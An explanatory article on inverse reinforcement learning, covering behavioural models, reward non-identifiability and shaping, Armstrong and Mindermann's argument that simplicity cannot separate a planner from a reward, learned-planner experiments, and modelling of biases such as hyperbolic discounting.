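# Inverse reinforcement learning without the assumptions of optimality and a fixed reward

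## What standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, a numerical score for good and bad outcomes, and a machine learns by trial and error to maximise it. IRL starts from observed behaviour and works back to the reward. Stuart Russell posed the task in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Papers often call it the expert, but "demonstrator" is the better word because much of the difficulty comes from agents who are not experts.

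Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it where nobody can write the reward by hand. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, a 2024 project on Google Maps. The project fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust also note that economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, using much the same mathematics under the name dynamic discrete choice.

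### The decision model and the inverse problem

Nearly all of this work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). For a cyclist crossing a city, the states are the junctions and the actions are the streets leading out of each one. Transition probabilities give the chance of arriving at each next junction after choosing a street, and a reward function assigns a number to each state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

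A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there onwards. For the best possible policy, two equations (the Bellman equations) tie these quantities together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. A computer can solve the equations by starting from any guess at V and applying them repeatedly, because each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

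Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took an MDP with the reward missing, together with a policy that is optimal in it, and asked which rewards could have produced that policy. They considered rewards that depend on the state alone. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer, sets out their answer. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state, write R for the list of rewards, one per state, and P₁ and Pₐ for the transition probabilities under action 1 and under some other action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

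(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is just the list of state values for someone who keeps following the policy. So the condition amounts to this: in no state would a single departure from the policy lead, on average, to a better place.

These constraints are linear in R, so linear programming can find a solution quickly, but a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell added preferences for rewards that separate the demonstrated action from the next best one by a wide margin, and for rewards that are small and mostly zero. These preferences are heuristics, as Ng and Russell called them, and nothing in the demonstrated behaviour supports them.

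### Three models of behaviour

To infer a reward from actions, the observer needs an assumption about how rewards produce actions. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and find that most IRL algorithms use one of three such models.

Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator is exactly optimal, taking only actions with the highest value. This assumption conflicts with real data. Rawat and Rust explain that an MDP typically has a single best action in each state, so an optimal agent should take the same action every time it returns to a state, but people don't always do so.

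Boltzmann rationality lets the demonstrator make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random. As β grows, the behaviour approaches exact optimality.

In the third model, maximum causal entropy, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its own choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. A number α sets the weight of the bonus. Ziebart developed this model from the approach that he and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) to model noisy, imperfect navigation and driving data. The best policy again has the exponential form above, with 1/α in place of β, but Q now comes from a "soft" version of the Bellman equations, in which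 the value of a state is α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α) instead of the largest Q(s, a). If a junction offers two streets, each worth 1, and α = 1, its ordinary value is 1 and its soft value is 1 + ln 2, about 1.69.

A maximum-entropy demonstrator therefore favors states where several reasonably good actions are available. A Boltzmann demonstrator sometimes makes errors but evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with two train routes, one direct and one slightly faster but dependent on catching every connection. Someone who knows they sometimes make mistakes may sensibly take the direct train, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this caution.

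The word "causal" matters when actions have random outcomes. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) show that the simpler 2008 formula then treats the demonstrator almost as if it could choose a lucky outcome in exchange for a reward penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that outcome's probability, so the modeled demonstrator takes reckless risks. The causal version counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what it knew when it made them.

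The exponential formula can also describe a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets out the economists' account, in which the demonstrator always chooses the best action, but its rewards include small shocks that it can see and the observer can't. If those shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities exactly match those of maximum causal entropy. An observer with choice data alone therefore can't tell whether a cyclist sometimes blunders or sometimes has a private reason for a choice.

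Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann model for Bayesian inference. The observer starts with a prior, which gives each possible reward function a probability before any behaviour is seen. The observer then multiplies each reward's prior probability by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, and rescales the results. This gives a distribution over rewards instead of a single guess. They proved that Ng and Russell's method is a special case, which returns the single most probable reward when the policy is optimal and fully known and the prior favours rewards near zero. They recommend the mean of the distribution instead, since the distribution often has several separate peaks.

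### What the models have in common

All of these methods rest on the same picture of the demonstrator, and it has four parts.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is optimal apart from random noise. In each formula, a better action is never less likely than a worse one, so none of them can describe a person who reliably chooses the worse action. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator does not explore on purpose. The demonstrators in their simulations were slightly suboptimal. Some were learners stopped shortly before they reached the optimal policy, and others were planners that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method still recovered rewards closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's method did. This is evidence that the Bayesian method tolerates mild, unsystematic errors, but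 little evidence that it tolerates larger or systematic ones.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the demonstrator has one reward, which never changes. The Bayesian version builds this in by multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions, all computed from the same reward, to get the probability of the whole record. If the cyclist wanted speed in the morning and scenery in the evening, the calculation would still run without any error and return some blend of the two.

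Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Ramachandran and Amir use the state alone, to avoid overfitting, while Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state. None of them lets it depend on earlier states or actions. A cyclist who dislikes taking the same street two days running therefore falls outside the model, unless the observer includes yesterday's route in the state.

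Finally, standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs about the world are correct. This assumption is easy to overlook because no formula states it. The Bellman equations simply use the same transition probabilities p for how the world works and for what the demonstrator expects. So if a cyclist rides into a closed street because she hasn't heard about the roadworks, it looks to the observer as if she wanted to reach a dead end. The observer usually treats the discount factor as known too. Van der Laan and colleagues do so on the grounds that choices don't reveal it without further assumptions.

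### Why the reward stays ambiguous

Even if all four assumptions hold and the observer has unlimited data, the reward is not identifiable, meaning that the data cannot determine it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes the changes to a reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. These are multiplying it by a positive number, adding a constant, and potential shaping, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues) describes as moving reward around in time.

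Shaping works as follows. Pick any function c that gives each state a number, and add to the reward of each action

c(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) c(s′)

Let c be 5 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Every action taken at the bridge then earns 5 more, and taking any street that leads straight to the bridge earns 4.5 less. At the junction before the bridge, the later 5 is discounted to 4.5, so the two changes cancel. Over a whole journey, everything cancels except c at the starting point, which is the same for every policy. Adding a constant k to all rewards is also a case of shaping, with c equal to k/(1 − γ) in every state.

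Van der Laan and colleagues state that, for maximum causal entropy with a known α, two rewards that depend on state and action give the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that demonstrations of the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can help resolve this ambiguity.

Skalse and Abate prove that when all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour, it doesn't matter which one the observer learns as long as it is used in the same environment, but that good behaviour isn't guaranteed in a new one. In the bridge example, suppose the city reroutes one of the streets so that it no longer reaches the bridge. The learned reward still deducts 4.5 for that street, but the 5 that used to balance it is no longer added, so a machine using the learned reward will avoid a good road.

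One response is to stop choosing. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour under the stated assumptions; for exact optimality, that means all rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal. The notion was implicit in Ng and Russell's paper, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes, and Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, made it an object of study in its own right. They showed that a reward is feasible exactly when it splits into two parts. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, give the split in a form equivalent to

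r(s, a) = −ζ(s, a) · 1[the demonstrator never takes a in s] + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. The V terms are the shaping part, and V can be any function of the state. The ζ term is the advantage part. It is a penalty, zero or larger, on actions that the demonstrator never takes, and its size is free because the behaviour shows only that those actions are no better. Exact optimality therefore leaves far more open than the noisy models do.

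Adding restrictions to narrow the feasible set can make it sensitive to small errors. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that small errors in the observer's transition probabilities cause only small errors in the full feasible set. They also showed that this guarantee fails under the common requirement that reward depend on the state alone. In their counterexample, the demonstrator's action leads to the first of two states with a probability just over one half, but the observer estimates it as just under one half. This error reverses which state the demonstrator seems to prefer. With rewards between −1 and 1, the true and estimated sets are then at least 1 apart, however small the error in the probability.

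### A demonstrator who picks A three times in four

An example with a single choice shows how the three behavioural models apply to data. A demonstrator repeatedly chooses between actions A and B in the same state, where either action ends the episode, and picks A three times in four.

An exactly optimal demonstrator who strictly preferred A would always take it, so a strict preference cannot explain the three-to-one split between A and B. The only feasible rewards make A and B equally good, and the split is then an accident. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli observe that under exact optimality it matters only whether the demonstrator ever plays an action, not how often. A ninety-nine-to-one split would give the same feasible rewards.

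Under Boltzmann rationality, the observer infers the difference in value between A and B from how often the demonstrator chooses each. Dividing the probability of A by that of B gives exp(β(Q(A) − Q(B))) = 3, so the difference is ln 3 / β, or about 1.10 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 2. A careful demonstrator with a mild preference can therefore behave identically to a careless one with a strong preference, and the size of the inferred reward depends on how much noise the observer assumes. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of fixing the noise level at 1 and measuring rewards in those units.

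The ratio of two reward gaps does not depend on β, provided that β is the same in both situations. If the same demonstrator picks C over D nine times in ten, the second gap is ln 9 / β, which is twice the first. An unknown kind of irrationality distorts the inferred reward much more than an unknown amount of noise does.

The example also shows that a good fit proves little. If A has a reward of ln ¾ (about −0.29) and B has a reward of ln ¼ (about −1.39), the model with β = 1 reproduces the data perfectly. Van der Laan and colleagues show that in an MDP of any size, under maximum causal entropy, the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities is always a reward that explains them.

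### Two loops, one inside the other

Most standard algorithms find a reward by trial and correction. Gleave and Toyer's procedure for maximum causal entropy is typical. It describes each state and action by a list of features, such as distance and steepness for a street, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. An outer loop chooses the weights, and an inner loop then solves the MDP for them by iterating the soft Bellman equations until the values settle. This gives the policy that the chosen reward implies (one such full computation is a Bellman solve). The outer loop compares the features that this policy would accumulate with those that the demonstrator accumulated, shifts the weights towards the features the demonstrator had more of, and repeats the process. Each shift also raises the probability of the observed actions, provided that the step is small enough and the data plentiful.

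In the choice between A and B, suppose B's reward is fixed at 0, A's reward starts at 0, and α = 1. The implied policy picks A half the time and the demonstrator picks it three quarters of the time, so with a step size of 1, A's reward rises by 0.25. The policy then picks A about 56% of the time, which is still too low, so the next step raises the reward to about 0.44. The steps shrink as the two frequencies approach each other, and the reward settles at ln 3. The inner loop is trivial here because nothing follows the choice, but in a city of junctions, every small change to the weights can alter the value of every state.

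Ramachandran and Amir's sampler has the same structure. It steps at random from one reward to a neighbouring one on a grid, checks whether the old optimal policy is still optimal, and re-solves the MDP if it isn't. It then accepts or rejects the step based on how probable the new reward is relative to the old one. Because neighbouring rewards usually have similar optimal policies, the sampler can start each new solution from the last one and finish in only a few rounds.

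## Inferring the reward when the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

Standard inverse reinforcement learning fixes the behavioural model and searches only for the reward. This works if the observer knows how well the demonstrator turns its goals into actions, but often the observer doesn't. A man who keeps missing his train may care about punctuality and plan badly, or he may plan well and not mind the wait. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without any assumption about the demonstrator's rationality. They proved that any reward is then consistent with the demonstrator's behaviour, and argued that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

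### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

In their formulation, a person consists of a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each state and action. The planner takes in a reward function and outputs a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R). The observer sees π and tries to infer p and R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

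Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so further observation can't teach it anything. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy. To prove this, take any policy π and any reward R, and let p be the planner that outputs π no matter what reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, which is all that compatibility requires.

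The proof is very easy, but the ambiguity is much worse than the ambiguity from reward shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Here the candidates include both R and −R, and the best policy under R is the worst under −R. Observing more environments can help with shaping, but it doesn't help here because an unrestricted planner can respond to each new environment in any way.

A machine also can't guarantee low regret by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. This is because no policy can do well under both R and −R. Suppose that under R the best policy collects 10, the worst collects −10, and the machine's policy collects 4. Its regret is 6 if the true reward is R. If the true reward is −R,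 the best policy collects 10 and the machine's collects −4, so its regret is 14. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 20, the difference between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them must be 10 or more.

### Three degenerate explanations of one cyclist

Suppose a cyclist makes three choices on her way to work: she buys a pastry at a bakery, waits at a red light, and takes the flat road instead of the hill. Her friends would say that she wants to get fit and stay alive, likes pastries a little, and gives in to whatever is pleasant right now. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction yields three other explanations that fit her behaviour equally well.

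| Explanation | Reward | Planner | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends' account | Fitness and safety matter a lot, pastries a little | Gives too much weight to the present | The pastry and the flat road |
| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Outputs "buy, wait, flat road" for any reward | None |
| Greedy planner | 1 for buying, waiting and the flat road, 0 for the alternatives | Picks the highest immediate reward | None |
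| Anti-greedy planner | −1 for buying, waiting and the flat road, 0 for the alternatives | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Every single choice |

Each degenerate pair reproduces all three choices, and a computer can build such pairs from a record of the behaviour, whatever the policy. The pairs have very different consequences if a machine takes over the steering and maximises the inferred reward. If the reward is zero, every action is equally good. The greedy planner's reward makes the machine keep repeating her habits, including the ones she regrets, while the anti-greedy planner's reward makes it skip the bakery, climb the hill and run the red light.

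### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

These degenerate pairs look contrived, but the standard scientific remedy for contrived explanations, preferring simple ones, does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object, and by this measure the degenerate pairs are among the simplest.

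The argument has two steps. Any compatible pair produces the policy once a program applies the planner to the reward, and that instruction is short. So the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. In the other direction, a program that already has the policy needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate pair, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else". Together, the steps give

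K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K is complexity and c is the length of the extra lines.

A similar argument applies to the sign of the reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the flipped pair fits the observed behavior whenever the original does, and the two minus signs barely lengthen the description. A simplicity measure therefore barely distinguishes a cyclist who wants to live and is fairly competent from one who wants to die and is very bad at achieving that.

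Program length depends on the programming language, and changing the language can shift lengths by any constant. One could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the friends' account of the cyclist and every other pair takes a million characters. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if turning any compatible pair into a degenerate or flipped one adds at most c to its length. Which values of c count as small is a judgement, but c is small for ordinary languages because picking the highest-scoring action takes one short loop. Designing a language to favour the correct pair would require already knowing that pair.

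Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. A penalty on slow programs does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. The other two degenerate planners are slower, since the greedy one has to query the policy once for every available action, but a small trick speeds them both up. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest.

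The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are among the least complex, but not that the correct pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three qualitative arguments. First, a correct pair must include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When psychologists asked about the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between lotteries, participants gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A correct pair must include answers to such questions, which the behaviour doesn't determine. Third, people have looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour for a very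 long time and haven't found one.

### Testing the replies

The conjecture is the weak point of the argument, because a pair can be enormously complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If a person has goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may contain both. The degenerate pairs add lines to that program, so they would be slightly longer, and Occam's razor would favour the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's three arguments don't rule this out, because they show that the correct pair is complicated but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives.

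A counterargument is that the correct pair needs a longer program than the degenerate pairs because it yields more information. It gives both the behaviour and a detailed, state-by-state account of the person's mistakes, whereas the degenerate pairs give a trivial account in which the person makes either no mistakes or only mistakes. A program with two complicated, unrelated outputs must be longer than a program with only one of them. But this assumes that the behaviour and the account of the mistakes are unrelated. If the shortest program for the behaviour already computes the person's goals and plans, it needs little extra code to output the account of the mistakes.

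The dispute therefore depends on whether the most compact description of a brain divides into something like a reward and something like a planner. A clean division would be surprising, because habit, imitation and reflex drive much of what people do, and even with a complete list of the brain's parts, someone would have to decide which ones count as goals. The conjecture is unproved, but assuming it is false looks risky.

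The same ambiguity exists in physics, but it is a more serious problem when inferring rewards. A theory in which the universe starts from nothing and a single "law" lists everything that ever happens would fit all the data. Physicists can test laws separately from starting conditions by running the same laws from many starting points of their choosing, but an observer of people cannot give a cyclist a chosen reward and watch how she plans for it. Two cancelling minus signs in a physical theory are also harmless, because they cancel in every prediction. An observer who infers a reward, however, takes R out of the pair and maximises it alone. If R has the wrong sign, the planner's minus sign no longer cancels it, and the observer minimises what the person wants.

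The replies do make the result look weaker in one respect, because a pair that is almost as simple as another can still be much less probable. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability, so if the two minus signs add ten bits, the flipped pair is about a thousand times less probable than the original. The prior therefore favours the right sign, but this preference comes from a convention of the programming language, and a language whose basic operation is minimising instead of maximising could reverse it.

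### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that no observation could establish and that pick out some ways of splitting a policy into a planner and a reward as reasonable. One example is the assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. They compare this to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They also note that people constantly judge each other's wishes and failings, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

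Such assumptions might come from observing the computations in the demonstrator's brain. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. If she wants the money, she calls because she works out from the cards that she will probably win, whereas if she wants to flatter him, she calls because she judges from his confident manner that she will probably lose. Someone who could read these computations could tell the motives apart, even though the action is the same. Reading them would require a further assumption about which signals in Alice's brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

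### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an observer can infer the reward with only mild assumptions. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Modeling a specific bias by hand can also do harm if the bias is the wrong one. Shah and colleagues instead used a neural network to learn the planner.

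They required the demonstrator to plan in the same way in similar environments. This excludes planners that respond arbitrarily to each environment, but it leaves the sign problem in place, because someone who consistently minimises −R looks just like someone who consistently maximises R. So they tried two further assumptions, one at a time:

- The observer knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks and then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.
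- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The observer first trains the planner on simulated optimal agents, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the real demonstrations.

The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate repeated applications of the Bellman equations. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any part of it would alter the output. The same training method can therefore fit either the planner or the reward when the other is known.

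The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. One agent was optimal and five had biases. Two of the biased agents discounted the future hyperbolically, which makes a nearby reward disproportionately tempting. The naive one didn't foresee the temptation and got stuck at small rewards, while the sophisticated one foresaw it and took a longer, more dangerous detour. An overconfident agent overestimated the probability of a move's most likely outcome and took shortcuts near penalties, an underconfident agent underestimated that probability, and a myopic agent looked only a few steps ahead. Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula. With 8,000 demonstrations per experiment, Shah and colleagues measured the percentage of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the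 inferred reward. The table gives some of their results.

| Demonstrator | Network assuming optimality | Network assuming Boltzmann noise | Planner learned, some rewards known | Planner learned, near-optimality assumed | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
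| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

When the same kind of network did the planning in both cases, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. But the network only approximates good planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. They concluded that the benefit of learning biases is much smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner.

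That conclusion is based on the optimal demonstrator, and their full results are more favorable to learned planners. The exact planner scored highest for every noise-free demonstrator, including the biased ones, probably because an agent that ends up at the best square shows where that square is, even if it takes a poor route. With noisy demonstrators, the exact planner's score ranged from about 9% to 92%, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was clearly lower than that of either learned planner. Shah and colleagues didn't report an exact planner fitted to the noise, which would have been a stronger baseline. In these 2019 results, the approximation lowered the score more than the biases did, but noise, which is also present in human behavior, lowered it more than either.

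A side experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When the network learned the planner and the rewards together, without the initial training on optimal agents, it predicted the demonstrators' moves in new grids better than any other version did. For the optimal demonstrator, its accuracy was 72%, against 64% with the initial training. Yet pursuing the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, so choosing between the two versions by predictive accuracy would have selected the one that was worse at inferring rewards.

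### Modelling mistakes that people repeat

Later work on human models kept the assumption of near-optimality but changed what it applies to. In the Boltzmann model, each choice is drawn independently, so a mistake today doesn't change the prediction for tomorrow. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, observe that real people are consistent. Their example is a commuter who could take the quick route B but has taken route A four days in a row. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model and knows that the commuter only wants to get to work still predicts B on the fifth day.

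They apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the policy π earns on average. The commuter draws a policy once and then sticks to it. The observer treats this formula as a prior and updates it after every action. The prior also includes a setting α for how strongly people tend to fix on one action in each state. With their value of α = 0.2 and two routes, and leaving the reward aside, four days on route A raise the predicted probability of A on the fifth day from 50% to 95%. The extra length of route A lowers the figure somewhat.

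An exact calculation over all policies is infeasible, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained two networks. One turns random numbers into varied but mostly good policies, and the other predicts the next action from the earlier ones. They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup together. The Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate human players, though it needed no human data in advance and adapted to each player during a game of under three minutes.

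In these tests the observer knew the reward, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference for later. But their formula implies that an observer who treats each repetition of a routine as a separate choice will become far too sure of the preferences it infers. Under the Boltzmann model, four mornings on route A are four separate pieces of evidence that the commuter likes route A, but they amount to little more than one if the commuter chose a fixed habit once. The new model does not avoid the impossibility theorem, because "better policies are more likely" is a normative assumption. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that it may fail for people who are very far from optimal.

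*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets the rationality parameter β vary from state to state, so a person can be careful in some states and careless in others. This fits more kinds of behaviour, but if β varies freely, the observer can no longer compare the strengths of preferences in different states. If a person picks their favoured option nine times out of ten in one state and three times out of four in another, they may simply have been more careful in the first.

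### When the demonstrator misperceives the outcomes

A person can also plan sensibly from distorted experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. The user learns by Thompson sampling. She keeps a probability distribution over each option's chance of success, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. The observer sees her choices, but not the real outcomes or how she interprets them.

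A static bias has two numbers. The user registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v, whatever she believes at the time. An option with a true success rate μ then seems to her to have the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose that two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and that the user fails to notice half of all successes (u = 0.5) but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0). To her, the options seem to succeed 40% and 20% of the time. Compare her with an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and whose options really do succeed 40% and 20% of the time. Both users have the same chance of choosing each option first and, whichever they choose, the same chance of recording a success. The same record leads both to the same new beliefs, and so to the same chances for the next choice. This holds at every step, so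 the two users' choices follow the same probabilities throughout.

Biechy and colleagues prove this for any number of options and any static bias. Therefore, no test based on choices alone can distinguish the biased user from her unbiased twin better than chance. In their simulations, standard classifiers scored 50.0%.

In this example the user still ranks the options correctly, so an observer who only wants to know which option is better will get it right. Under the formula, the apparent gap between two options is (u − v) times the true gap, so the order is preserved when u is larger than v. When u equals v, all options look alike, and when u is smaller than v, the order reverses. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, for instance, the 80% option seems to succeed 40% of the time and the 40% option 60% of the time, and the user drifts towards the worse one. Even when the order is preserved, the size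 of the gap is distorted. In the first example, switching to the better option really adds 0.4 successes per try but seems to add only 0.2. If switching is worthwhile only when it adds more than 0.3 successes per try, the user will wrongly refuse to switch, and an observer who trusts her behaviour will make the same mistake.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the user always recognizes a success, but the more confident she is in an option, the more likely she is to mistake its failures for successes. She can therefore settle permanently on an inferior option. In one simulation with four options, she had lost 17 times as much reward as an unbiased user after 1,000 rounds. It is an open question whether passive observation can reveal this kind of bias.

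An observer who can intervene can test whether a user is biased by waiting until she is confident in an option and then making it fail many times in a row. Suppose her initial confidence is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, an expected success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate drops to 5 in 22, about 23%, and she switches to another option. A user who sees every failure as a success now estimates 21 in 22, about 95%, and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures separates the two types with any desired reliability, provided that the user is confident enough at the start and the bias is strong enough. Their formula guaranteed a 90% separation within 260 rounds, and in simulation 16 were enough. A gentler version, which lets the user choose freely and makes the option fail only when she picks it,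 took 27 rounds but imposed about 40% fewer failures on unbiased users.

The same test can't distinguish the user who overlooks half of her successes from her unbiased twin. She never mistakes a failure for a success, so both see a forced failure as a failure and react in the same way. If a static bias sometimes makes a user see failures as successes, forced failures do produce a difference, but nobody has worked out how large it is. The guarantee for confirmation bias also assumes that the user fits one of two fully specified models, and a real person might stay with a failing option out of habit or loyalty. Biechy and colleagues haven't tried the method on people. They note that 16 forced failures in a row would drive many real users away, and they believe systems should never fabricate outcomes, so a usable version would have to rely on real counter-evidence and the user's consent.

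## Modelling known biases and false beliefs

An observer who knows how a demonstrator goes wrong can correct for it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply this knowledge, so it has to come from elsewhere, and psychology is an obvious place to look. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds two familiar human failings, giving in to temptation and acting on false beliefs, into the planner. One of its examples is a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model that treats every lapse as random noise may predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

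### Hyperbolic discounting

The standard discount factor shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay, so two rewards keep their order as both come closer. Hyperbolic discounting instead divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting, so the reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

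Suppose k = 1 and a woman is walking to a restaurant five minutes away, where a meal is worth 10 to her. A shop three minutes away on the same road sells donuts worth 6 to her. She will eat only one of the two.

| Moment | Donut | Meal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | 6/(1 + 3) = 1.5 | 10/(1 + 5) = 1.67 |
| One minute later | 6/(1 + 2) = 2 | 10/(1 + 4) = 2 |
| At the donut shop | 6/(1 + 0) = 6 | 10/(1 + 2) = 3.33 |

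She sets out for the meal, is undecided after a minute, and buys the donut. The rewards stay the same, and only the delays change.

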